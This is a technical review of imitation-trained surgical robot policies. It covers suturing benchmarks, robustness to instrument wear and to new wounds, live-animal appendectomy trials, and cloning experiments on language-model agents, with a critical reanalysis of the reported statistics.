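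The benchmark also measures precision. A researcher marks the intended entry and exit points with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, then selects them in the endoscope image. The ultraviolet light is off while the robot sews, so the ink doesn't appear in the camera images. Afterwards the researcher turns the light on and measures the distance from each mark to the suture. Drawing the two selected points on the policy's input image reduced the average entry error from 3.2 mm to 1.3 mm for ACT and from 3.9 mm to 1.0 mm for $\pi_0$.

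Haworth and colleagues then compared four policies over ten procedures each, resetting the scene after any failed step so they could still test the next step.

| Policy | Pickup and handover | Throw | Pull-through | Knot | Whole stitch unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| $\pi_0$ | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GR00T N1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

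ACT, the only one of the four models without large-scale pretraining, did best, although its lead over $\pi_0$ narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. The researchers suggest that a small, fairly uniform dataset suits a small model, and that general robot pretraining has little in common with suturing on a dVRK. When $\pi_0$ was trained without its robot pretraining, it completed 11 of 40 steps instead of 21. The researchers call this loss small and cite it as support, but the pretraining probably did help $\pi_0$, though not enough to match ACT.

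The researchers stopped training each model when its error on held-out demonstrations was lowest, which for $\pi_0$ and GR00T N1 often happened early. That error is a poor predictor of success on the robot, so this choice may have put the large models at a disadvantage, since they might have improved with further training.

Surgical pretraining didn't always help either. A version of $\pi_0$ given extra training on 20,000 mostly gallbladder-related demonstrations completed 13 of 40 steps, compared with 21 for the ordinary version. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting GR00T-H's results to surgical pretraining in general, because its pretraining included the SutureBot recordings as well as other surgery.

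### Where 20 stitches failed

Nelson and colleagues gave GR00T-H 20 attempts at the whole SutureBot task. All 20 got past the handover, 12 got past the throw, and 5 finished with a knot. The team ran the same test on ACT, on GR00T-N1.6 (the general robot model from which GR00T-H was trained) and on LingBot-VA, which predicts upcoming video frames and works out movements from them. Four attempts by ACT, four by GR00T-N1.6 and one by LingBot-VA got past the throw, but none of these three models finished a stitch.

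Long tasks can fail more often than short ones for two reasons. Even if the steps don't affect one another, their success rates multiply, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed in only 59% of attempts. A poor early step may also leave the needle or thread somewhere unusual and make the next step harder. Theoretical bounds on compounding error address this second problem, in which the policy's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations.

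Nelson and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that policies need to withstand compounding errors, but multiplication alone could explain it. In a separate test that scored pickup and handover, throw and extraction, and knot-tying individually, GR00T-H averaged about 73%. Three success rates with that average have a product of at most

$$0.73^3 \approx 0.39,$$

or just under 8 finished stitches in 20. Five is well within chance of that. The same calculation gives ACT, which averaged about 50%, two or three stitches at best, and GR00T-N1.6, with 37%, about one. Their scores of zero need no further explanation.

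The earlier ACT result fits too. The success rates for its four steps multiply to $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \approx 0.26$, close to the 3 stitches it completed in 10 attempts. Most of the failures came from one step, pulling the needle and thread through. If ACT had managed that step 90% of the time instead of 40%, the product would have been 0.58. GR00T-H's failures were more evenly spread, with 8 at the throw and 7 during extraction and knot-tying.

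These calculations do not rule out self-induced shift. To test for it directly, researchers could have the policy tie knots from thread positions left by its own throws, then from positions set up by a person, and compare the success rates.

Sequences can also get harder as they go on. In *STITCH*, Hari, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a suturing robot from separately engineered steps instead of training it to imitate the whole task. Over 15 trials, it completed an average of 2.93 stitches before failing, with a success rate of 69% per stitch. It reached three stitches in 73% of trials, compared with the roughly one third expected if every stitch had the same independent chance of success. It never closed the whole wound, so failures were concentrated in the later stitches. When a person could intervene up to twice per trial, with a single corrective movement each time, the average rose to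 4.47 stitches and the robot closed the whole wound in 20% of trials.

### A new wound and real tissue

Nelson and colleagues also tested a wound shape absent from the training data, lit by external lamps instead of the endoscope. GR00T-H succeeded in 54% of subtasks on average, GR00T-N1.6 in 30% and ACT in 5%. The paper's text gives 10 trials per subtask, while a figure caption gives 20. Twenty is more likely, because 10 trials of two steps each could not produce rates such as the 42.5% for throwing and extracting the needle.

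GR00T-H outperformed its base model mainly in handling the needle. It scored 42.5% against 5% on the throw and extraction, and 70% against 40% on the pickup and handover. On knots, the two scored nearly the same, at 50% and 45%.

GR00T-H scored higher than the base model on the new wound, but its score fell more. It lost about 19 percentage points from its 73% average on the familiar wound, while the base model lost 7, dropping from 37% to 30%. ACT lost 45. These figures come from separate small tests, but they suggest that surgical training mostly made GR00T-H better at suturing in general, and that it kept much of this advantage on the new wound.

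Haworth and colleagues changed the wound and the lighting separately, with ten procedures for each condition. ACT's total fell from 30 successful steps out of 40 to 18 on unfamiliar wounds and to 19 under dimmer light from the side. The total for $\pi_0$ fell only from 21 to 19 on unfamiliar wounds, but it dropped to 7 under the new lighting. When ACT did pierce an unfamiliar wound, its average entry error was 1.2 mm, no worse than the 1.5 mm on the familiar one. However, this average excludes attempts that never made a puncture, so a policy that often fails can still have a low entry error.

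Nelson and colleagues divided a stitch into 29 subtasks and tested GR00T-H ten times on each, using pork belly with the skin on. Its average success rate was 64%. It picked up the needle in all ten trials and passed it between grippers in nine or ten. It held the wound open in four, and cut the thread in two trials at one step and three at another. Nelson and colleagues suggest that cutting may be difficult because the movement is quick and precise.

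A robot that could do 64% of the steps on average would still almost never finish the stitch. The researchers single out the ten weakest steps, which have success rates of 20% to 80%. Without retries, multiplying these rates gives about one complete stitch in 4,500 attempts, even if the other 19 steps never failed. The researchers had fine-tuned the policy on recordings of the specific task, so the experiment measures skill on real tissue more than the ability to handle something unfamiliar. They add that the policy cannot detect a tissue tear or a failed instrument.

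GR00T-H had already trained on the SutureBot recordings. After fine-tuning on a third of them, about two hours, it matched ACT at 47%, while GR00T-N1.6 reached 20%. GR00T-H also outperformed the base model on two other robots, with 5.2 hours of fine-tuning data for CMR Surgical's Versius and only 22 minutes for Virtual Incision's MIRA.

### Worn instruments and replaced cameras

Nelson and colleagues report that instruments wore down and cameras were replaced during these trials. ACT did worse than in the original SutureBot study, while GR00T-H still finished 25% of its stitches. They suggest that training on Open-H makes a policy more resilient to gradual hardware changes.

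ACT went from 3 whole stitches in 10 attempts to none in 20, and its average over the three parts of the task fell from 80% to about 50%. But the test setup had changed as well as the equipment. In their main comparison, Haworth and colleagues kept the robot and pad in fixed positions and moved only the needle, whereas Nelson and colleagues changed the robot's configuration, the pad position and the needle placement for every trial. This harder test could account for some or all of ACT's decline.

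There is also no earlier score for GR00T-H with new instruments, so the effect of wear on its performance can't be judged. It might have finished 25% of stitches with new instruments, in which case wear had no effect, or 50%, in which case wear halved its completion rate.

The trials allow a fair comparison of policies on worn equipment. GR00T-H, GR00T-N1.6 and ACT each made one attempt in every set-up before the researchers changed it, so no policy had better tools than the others. If the policies were equally good, five stitches against none would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and 12 successful throws against 4 about 2% of the time. GR00T-H was probably the better policy under those conditions, but its advantage may have been just as large on new instruments.

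If GR00T-H is less sensitive to wear, pooled data may not be the reason. GR00T-H receives no joint readings as input, so faulty readings cannot directly affect its output. Haworth and colleagues list real-time motion data among the inputs to their policies. If ACT still received those data in the later trials, part of the difference could come from the inputs rather than the range of training recordings. GR00T-H's separate output layer for each robot would not correct for wear, because it is fitted during training and does not change as cables stretch afterwards.

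Alternating new and worn instruments, while keeping the cameras, pad and lighting the same, would show whether wear lowers a policy's success rate. Each policy would need enough trials with both sets to detect a drop.

### Changing the instrument on purpose

Paradis and colleagues ran a related test in 2020, using three needle drivers of the same type whose cables behaved differently. The robot moved small blocks from peg to peg, a standard exercise for surgeons. When it followed a planned path using its own position readings, it succeeded in 73%, 31% and 47% of transfers with the three instruments. The researchers then trained a network on short human corrections, each about two seconds long. The network used an overhead camera image to predict a small sideways step towards the target and to determine when to stop. Letting the network correct the robot's position for half a second before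 each grasp or release raised success to at least 99% with all three instruments.

This is strong evidence that visual feedback can compensate for differences between cables, but it does not show that a suturing policy would work equally well, because the blocks were rigid, the overhead camera had a clear view, and a planner handled everything except the final adjustment.

Haworth and colleagues made a larger change when they switched the forceps on the left arm and the needle driver on the right. ACT still completed 9 of 10 throws, but its successful pickups fell from 9 in 10 to 1 and its knots from 9 to 2. Because the switch changed the shape and appearance of the jaws as well as the cables, these results are weak evidence about the effects of wear.

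Position errors also vary across a robot's workspace because its joint angles change. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, tested this by moving a peg-placing task sideways. Replaying a recorded movement succeeded in all 20 trials at the original position and after a 2 cm shift, but in none after a 4 cm shift. A learned controller succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at the original position, 15 after a 4 cm shift and 11 after a 6 cm shift.

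They had trained that controller in simulation with a different random error of up to 0.05 radians in every joint. On an arm section 10 cm long, a 0.05-radian error moves the end by 5 mm. They first trained a teacher policy that was given the true position of every joint. A second policy, given only the faulty readings and five tracked points on the instrument, then attempted the task, and the teacher supplied the right action for each state the second policy reached. The simulator can provide as much of this on-policy correction as training needs, without a surgeon.

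The simulated errors stayed constant throughout each attempt, whereas real cable errors depend on the instrument's most recent movements. Another common simplification is to add random noise to the robot's commands. *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025) tested a grasping controller under five disturbances, including such noise, and the controller succeeded in at least 55% of trials under each. But random noise tends to average out over many movements, while a stretched cable can push the tip in the same direction every time.

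The correction in Yan and colleagues' controller also depends on a clear view of the instrument. In another test, with ten trials per condition, hiding two of the five tracked points cut the number of successes from 9 to 3, and hiding four cut it to zero. An operator had to mark the points by hand at the start of each run, and the tracking was unreliable when the lighting changed or something blocked the view. Tissue, thread and blood would often cause both problems during a real stitch.

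## Trials in live animals

Live animals bleed and breathe, so trials in them change many conditions that bench tests hold constant. Few imitation-trained controllers have been tested in live animals. In the most detailed trial, published in September 2026, a policy completed appendectomies in three of four live rabbits while a surgeon chose the stage of the operation. The preparations for that trial are as informative as the operations because, in several cases, a policy did well on recordings but badly in use.

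### Recording operations done by hand

Surgeons do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, and the endoscope video is the only record of how the instruments move. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes how a team in Seoul captured that movement with a small sensor unit fixed to the instrument's shaft.

Each instrument enters the abdomen through a trocar, a narrow tube that acts as a pivot. The instrument can tilt in two directions, turn about its own axis and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the angles, and a distance sensor aimed down the shaft measures the distance to the trocar. Subtracting that distance from the length of the shaft gives the depth of the tip. A magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open. The depth readings had a typical error of 1.4 mm. Locating the shaft from endoscope images instead gave a median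 error of 10.7 mm.

The sensors also had different delays. In the first version of the unit, depth readings arrived about a third of a second later than angle readings, so each recorded movement combined a current angle with an old depth. The team measured the delays against a robot arm whose position it knew, then shifted each signal to match the video. In a simulator, a policy trained on the corrected recordings lifted the appendix in 81% of runs, compared with 19% for one trained on the uncorrected ones.

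The policy is a diffusion policy that receives the endoscope image, the angle and depth of both instruments, and the current phase of the operation. The team withheld the jaw opening because, when the policy had that input, it learned that a closed jaw should keep closing, a case of causal confusion.

The final training set contains 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, totaling 135 minutes and recorded in one session. On average, there are more than 200 demonstrations per animal, each lasting under ten seconds. The surgeon repeatedly rehearsed the cut by pressing the electrosurgical unit's pedal with the current off. The surgeon divided the appendix only in the last recording from each animal, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations show current being applied to live tissue.

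### Three appendectomies in four rabbits

The team then tested the policy on four other rabbits in one day. Two general-purpose robot arms held a grasper and a dissector. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to set each phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the dissector, and cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
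|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not applicable |

In the first three animals, the policy went from the first approach to the cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm in an awkward joint position. The joint-limit controller stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the team finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of follow-up with no visible abnormality.

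The fourth case provides no evidence about the policy, but it is still a failure of the robot as a whole. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. Counting only the three cases in which the policy acted raises the lower end to 29%. The policy controlled the instruments for just over a minute in total.

Some of the safety results reflect the surrounding software. The cutting jaw was closed whenever the policy applied current, but the robot would not deliver current unless the jaw was closed. This shows that the interlock worked, but not whether the policy ever commanded current at the wrong moment. The trocar results are more informative about the policy's movements. Under policy control, the instrument shaft stayed within 0.84 mm of the pivot point, against a limit of 5 mm. Every reading above the limit that day occurred while a person was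 controlling the robot.

Before each handover, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' starting position with those in the demonstrations, presumably two angles and a depth for each instrument. In rabbits 2 and 3, two of the six were outside the demonstrated range, yet the policy finished in about half the time it took in rabbit 1. The policy could therefore succeed from a starting position that the demonstrations did not fully cover.

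This is a mild form of external shift, though. The correct plan stays the same when an instrument starts a little too deep or at an unusual angle, and the policy's outputs are movements relative to the current position. A count of measurements outside the range also doesn't show how far outside they were, and one just past the edge would test very little. The surgeon had also looked at the starting positions and decided to go ahead, which probably ruled out the worst ones. Unusual starting positions also don't test how the policy handles unusual anatomy, which a sample of four rabbits could easily miss.

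The cut may have been a harder test because electric current heats tissue and can produce smoke, and the training set had at most four examples of that. The policy still completed the cut in three animals, though the surgeon decided when the cutting phase began.

### The phase predictor's failure

The team had intended a second network to recognise the phase from the endoscope video. In the live animals, its output matched the surgeon's choice at only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random.

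The team attributes the failure to a change in the images from the robot's endoscope, and compares it to the drop in phase-recognition accuracy between hospitals. The phase predictor's design probably made the failure worse. Because the phases always occur in the same order, the predictor could move forward but never back, so a single early mistake was permanent. In tests on a dead rabbit, it typically reached the final phase within 11 seconds and stayed there.

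Errors in the predicted phase sharply reduce the policy's success rate. In the simulator, the policy completed its approach to the tissue in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, but in 25% when it relied on the predictor. Using a predictor trained on simulator images raised the lower rate only to 38%.

The team argues that the phase input adds little information and matters mainly because a wrong phase is so damaging. It bases this on a test in which removing the input from another policy did not significantly reduce progress. But that policy completed the approach in only two of 16 runs with the phase and one of 16 without it, so its performance was already too low to fall much.

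In the live trials, the movement policy still worked on images where the phase predictor failed. It did so while still receiving the predictor's estimates of how much of each phase had passed, because the surgeon's keypress replaced only the phase itself. A surgical robot may therefore still move skilfully when it cannot identify what it should be doing. Here the surgeon made that judgement, much as the surgeon in Dresden did by pointing at the bowel.

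### What dead tissue taught the policy

Before the live recordings, the team collected 533 demonstrations on two dead rabbits, with the appendix placed inside a training phantom. To test whether these demonstrations were a useful starting point, the team trained policies with and without them on different amounts of live data.

| Share of live recordings used | Prediction error, live recordings only | Prediction error, dead tissue first |
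|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.413 | 1.221 |
| 50% | 1.173 | 1.176 |
| 100% | 1.173 | 1.157 |

Recordings from dead tissue helped when live recordings were scarce and made almost no difference otherwise. One rabbit supplied about a quarter of the live recordings, so a group with access to only a few animals might still benefit from the dead-tissue recordings.

The team's conclusion that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because every version compared had some live training data. The recordings also differed in more than the tissue, since for the live animals the team redesigned the sensors, replaced the cutter with a dissector and put the trocars through a real abdominal wall. And the comparison relied on prediction error, which had already proved a poor guide in the same project.

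### Why prediction error misled

The team chose its policy by testing 31 designs in a simulator of the phantom and the organs inside it. Each design made 16 attempts of 15 seconds. An attempt counted as a trocar violation if the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the pivot point, which happens when a policy pushes hard against tissue or drives an instrument into the floor.

One series of designs differed only in how much of the image network the team retrained. The network is a stack of blocks pretrained on general images, and retraining more of them fits it more closely to the surgical recordings.

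| Blocks retrained | Prediction error | Trocar violations | Approach completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last one | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Each step lowered the error on held-out recordings, while violations rose from 1 in 16 runs to 11 in 16. The design with the lowest error was therefore the most dangerous in the series. The design with the highest error was not the best choice either, because retraining one block lowered the error and nearly doubled the share of completed approaches. Violations alone are also a poor criterion, because a policy that does nothing never commits one. GR00T-H, the model pretrained on Open-H, had few violations, but none of its 24 saved versions closed a jaw on tissue.

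Prediction error measures performance only in situations that the demonstrator reached. The held-out recordings came from the same two dead rabbits and the same phantom as the training recordings, so a policy could lower its error by learning details specific to them. In the simulator, the policies' own movements determined which situations came next. The images were also computer-generated, while the training footage was real. The rise in violations may come from movements that led the policies outside their training data, from the change in appearance, or from both.

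How a robot uses a policy can matter as much as the policy itself. The team tested the same network with the robot carrying out either three movements or one between new predictions. The prediction error was 0.148 in both cases, but violations rose from 19% with three movements to 69% with one. This fits the theory that committing to short chunks of movements can keep errors from feeding back.

Prediction error can also fail to reveal faults in the recordings. The policy trained without the timing correction had a lower error, 0.138, than the one trained with it. Its held-out recordings contained the same delay as its training recordings, so it scored well by reproducing the delay.

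Averaging error over all steps can also hide a critical mistake. Suppose an instrument advances 1 mm at each of 99 steps and stops at the hundredth, just short of a vessel. A rule that copies the previous recorded action is wrong only at the last step, for an average error of 0.01 mm. A policy that is off by 0.05 mm at each of the first 99 steps but stops on time has about five times the average error. In use, the copying rule would repeat its own last movement and never stop.

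Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EndoRSI*, used recordings from a motorised endoscope to compare learned policies with a rule that ignored the camera and repeated the demonstrator's previous action. The rule had a lower prediction error than any of the policies. They also tested a plan for steering the endoscope into an opening, in which a learned policy aimed the tip and the endoscope advanced once the policy had predicted little bending four times in a row. The plan appeared to work when they replayed it on recordings. On the real device, in a phantom, it failed all 16 attempts, and a person had to press the emergency stop every time. The endoscope typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds. No recording contained the situations that the plan created, and the plan had no rule for stopping the device on contact.

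Ng and colleagues then used physical trials to revise a different policy, whose successes rose from 2 in 21 attempts to 17 in 21 over four versions. From the third version on, the training data included failed attempts, relabelled so that the policy learned not to advance in the situations that had preceded failure. A policy updated only on its own successes succeeded in 3 of 21 attempts. The two policies also differed in their instructions and settings, so the relabelled failures may not explain the whole gap.

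The rabbit team's simulator also had limits. The chosen policy violated the trocar limit in 19% of simulated runs but never in about 18 minutes of control on a dead rabbit. The team ran only that policy on the real robot, so nobody knows whether the designs that looked dangerous in simulation would also have been dangerous on the robot.

### Planned stitches and simulated practice

Earlier robots had operated on live animals without learning from demonstrations. In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joined sections of pig intestine by keyhole surgery, following a planned sequence of stitches on specially marked tissue. Axel Krieger, who led the work, compared this to driving along "a carefully mapped route", according to The Robot Report. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that in four pigs STAR placed and spaced its stitches more consistently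 than expert surgeons.

Consistent stitches can still take several attempts. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66% of stitches correctly at the first try in live animals, and the rest needed correction. STAR can work only where it has marks and a plan, but this also makes some unfamiliar cases easy to recognise, because an engineer can program the robot to stop if a mark disappears. A cloned policy has no comparable list of conditions that must be met before it moves.

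In 2025, Yonghao Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong instead trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator called SurRoL, then used them on a real robot without further training. CUHK (2025) reports that the system retracted tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. One part of the system interprets the endoscope image and estimates depth, the learned policy determines how to move, and a conventional controller continually corrects the instrument's position using the camera view.

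This division could help with changes in appearance, because the policy can work from the positions of objects while the image component handles colour and lighting. CUHK states that performance stayed stable when tissue appearance and lighting changed. The live-tissue evidence for this comes from one pig of about 30 kg, operated on in a supervised safety mode, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery*. The trial involved no human patients, although the title calls it a "clinical validation".

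Separating perception from control does not help when the perception is wrong. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that held the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. One network identified the phase of the operation, the instruments and the tissues, and a set of rules based on expert practice decided when to move the camera. The robot needed no manual help for 90.8% of the operation with a surgeon of 27 years' experience, compared with 76.6% with a surgeon of five years' experience. People had to adjust the camera four times during the less experienced surgeon's operation.

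In the second operation, the pig's bowel swelled until it looked like connective tissue. When the surgeon steadied it with an ultrasonic scalpel, the system misinterpreted the scene and moved the camera when it should have kept it still. Gao and colleagues partly attribute the swelling to the surgeon's handling. The person working beside a robot can therefore cause external shift, and a less experienced surgeon may create more situations missing from the training data. But each surgeon performed only one operation, so differences between the animals could explain the gap just as well.

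### Other imitation-trained controllers in animals

Before the rabbit policy, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI co-pilot bronchoscope robot* that an imitation-trained controller could work inside a live animal. Their controller steers a thin camera through the airways. The doctor chooses left, right, up, down or forward, and the controller makes the fine movements that keep the camera centred.

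The policy learned from a computer program that knew the camera's exact position in a virtual airway and could calculate the correct movement from anywhere, so the team could use DAgger without tiring a human expert. The policy was still sensitive to changes in appearance. After training on plain pink virtual airways, it completed 32% of the paths through a different airway with realistic walls. It completed 93% when the team made the training images look real and varied them at random.

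In one live pig, a doctor with limited experience steered with the policy's help, and an expert steered without it. Over eight trials, the average distance from the centre of the airway was 11.4 pixels with the policy and 16.3 for the expert. This is encouraging for a task in which the correct action is nearly always to stay in the middle. But both the doctor and the assistance differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the policy's effect. Repeated trials in one pig are also weak evidence about other airways.

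Other groups have reported less evidence. Mazza and colleagues showed preliminary runs of their bowel-retraction policy in live pigs but gave no success rates. They attributed failed grasps to poor depth perception. A review, *Artificial intelligence-assisted bronchoscopy for the diagnosis and treatment of pulmonary diseases*, describes a bronchoscope robot from Shanghai that learns from recorded expert hand movements and has been tested in animals, but it gives no numerical results.

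Some better-known studies were not live-animal tests of learned policies. Gao and colleagues list *SRT-H* among live-animal results, although all eight of its gallbladders were ex vivo. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026) reported operations on live pigs with a humanoid robot, but surgeons controlled the robot remotely (Shi, 2026, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*), so it did not test a learned policy. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of an imitation-trained surgical controller in a human patient.

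## Experiments on software agents trained by imitation

Researchers can run a software agent through hundreds of tasks in a day and change one condition at a time, so the results are less noisy than those from experiments on eight gallbladders or four rabbits. But the agents that most people use in late 2026 are a poor comparison for a surgical policy, because imitation is only one stage of their training.

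### Which agents resemble a surgical policy

A language model first learns to predict text on a vast range of subjects, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it on records of tasks done well, a form of behaviour cloning that they call supervised fine-tuning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this later training once depended on human demonstrations, but developers can now train models on rewards alone. By May 2026, AI companies were rapidly extending reinforcement learning to more kinds of tasks, according to Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Claude Why*.

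A leading agent's success on an unfamiliar task may come from its reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about cloning. The experiments that isolate cloning mostly use open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which are far weaker than the leading agents. The demonstrator is often a stronger language model instead of a person. It reads the same text as the agent that learns from it, so these experiments leave out one of the harder problems in surgery, where the surgeon may know things that the recording doesn't show.

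### New rules and new scenery

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared cloning with reinforcement learning on two tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It named compass directions in training, but had to choose between left and right turns in the test. The prompt always included the current rule.

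Other tests changed the appearance of the task but kept its rules. The model trained on black suits and then played with red ones, or trained on routes in New York and then navigated other cities. The researchers trained one copy of a lightly fine-tuned model on more demonstrations and another with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computing.

| Unfamiliar test | Starting model | More demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
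|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, new values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More demonstrations lowered the score in all six tests, and reinforcement learning raised it. In text navigation, the share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. The model probably kept naming compass directions after the prompt called for left and right turns, rather than losing its ability to navigate, because guessing among four turns would score much higher than 1.3%. Every demonstration used the compass rule, so a model that always named compass directions earned the same training score as one that followed the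 rule in the prompt.

All three percentages for new cities are multiples of one-eighteenth, so that test may have had only 18 routes. If so, the fall after more demonstrations was a single route, which could be chance. In the card game, the model still failed about 85% of hands under the new values after reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on feedback, because a checking program reported whether each answer was right and the model could then try again. With one attempt per hand, reinforcement learning added only 0.5 percentage points under the new rule, compared with 6 points with ten attempts.

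Reinforcement learning could not replace the demonstrations entirely. The model rambled and never improved if it had no fine-tuning first, which Chu and colleagues attribute to a base model that was poor at following instructions. Too much fine-tuning made the model stick to the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), which tested models on picture puzzles, also found that fine-tuning generalised less well than reinforcement learning, but in its tests an initial round of fine-tuning could make the later reinforcement learning less effective.

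The card and navigation experiments establish that more training on narrow demonstrations can make a model worse outside them. Similarly, the needle policies trained on 1,000 demonstrations, all on one practice pad, did no better on pig tissue than those trained on 500. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the card and navigation experiments as clear evidence that cloning memorises and reinforcement learning learns rules, but their design doesn't support that conclusion. The demonstrations for each task used a single rule, and a model can hardly learn to read the rule if it never changes.

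### What an agent learns from its own wrong moves

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, measured how much of the benefit of cloning remains in unfamiliar conditions. They trained models on eight kinds of task and, for three of these tasks, also tested the models on altered versions. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and its altered version uses unfamiliar rooms. BFCLv3 tests whether an agent can call software tools in the right order. In its altered version, a needed tool is missing, the user leaves out a detail, or the conversation is much longer. SearchQA has the agent search for answers, and its altered version uses other sets of questions. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

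| Task | Version | No demonstrations | Cloning | Best early-experience method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Familiar | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 |
| ALFWorld | Altered | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 |
| BFCLv3 | Familiar | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| BFCLv3 | Altered | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | Familiar | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 |
| SearchQA | Altered | 37.0 | 47.4 | 50.7 |

Cloning kept most of its benefit in unfamiliar rooms but almost none on the altered tool tasks, where the cloned model scored only half a point higher than a model that had seen no demonstrations. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, also gained only half a point on those tasks, though cloning had raised its score on familiar tasks from 10.6 to 26.7. A new room barely changes the plan for washing a cup, while a missing tool requires a step that the demonstrations may never have included, such as telling the user that the job cannot be done.

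Zhang and colleagues write that scores fell on the altered version of every task, but the SearchQA scores rose. The altered SearchQA questions were easier even for the untrained model, so the gain from cloning is a better measure. That gain fell from 20 points to about 10.

One remedy is to let the agent try actions that the expert did not take. At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposes several such actions, carries them out and records the results. Two methods train the model on these results, and neither needs a reward. The first trains the model to predict the results, such as the error message that follows an invalid date, before training it to imitate the expert as usual. The second prompts the model to compare the results and explain why the expert's action was better, then trains it to produce the explanation along with the action.

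On an online shopping task, an agent trained this way on one-eighth of the demonstrations did better than a clone trained on all of them. In unfamiliar rooms, the best method scored nearly as high as the clone did in familiar ones. The gap between familiar and altered tool tasks was harder to close. For Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, explanations raised the altered score from 5.3 to 13.8, but they also raised the familiar score from 21.3 to 29.3, so the gap shrank only from 16.0 to 15.5 points.

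The explanations helped only when the model had seen the results of its actions. In a comparison method, the model explained the expert's choices without trying any alternatives, and training on those explanations lowered its shopping score from 47.3 to 25.0. Cloning also damaged the model's ability to reason at length before acting. Forcing it to do so raised its household chores score slightly before cloning, from 25.0 to 28.4, but lowered the score after cloning from 80.5 to 25.8.

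The study included two web tasks but didn't test altered versions of either, so its results don't show how the agents would do on an unfamiliar site. The cloned models, which were small, completed only 4% to 6% of tasks on WebArena-Lite's simulated sites, even though they were trained on demonstrations from those sites. A drop from such a low score would be hard to measure.

### Handing a half-finished task to an expert

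In DAgger, an expert gives the right action for each state that the learner reaches. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to agents that fix software bugs. The student model starts on a bug, and after a random number of turns, up to 30, a stronger model takes over and finishes the task. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and the expert then located it, wrote a fix and tested it. Because the expert finishes each task, the researchers could check the fix with the software's own tests, and they discarded runs that failed. They trained the student only on the expert's part of each remaining run.

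The larger student model had 32 billion parameters and had already learned from 2,000 of the expert's demonstrations. It fixed 31.2% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Further training on 3,000 full demonstrations raised this to 36.0%. A mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations reached 39.0%, and adding about 1,000 more full demonstrations raised that to 40.0%.

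The gap between 36% and 40% is 20 bugs. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time, but both models were tested on the same bugs, which probably makes the comparison more precise. A smaller student also did better with corrections than with ordinary cloning.

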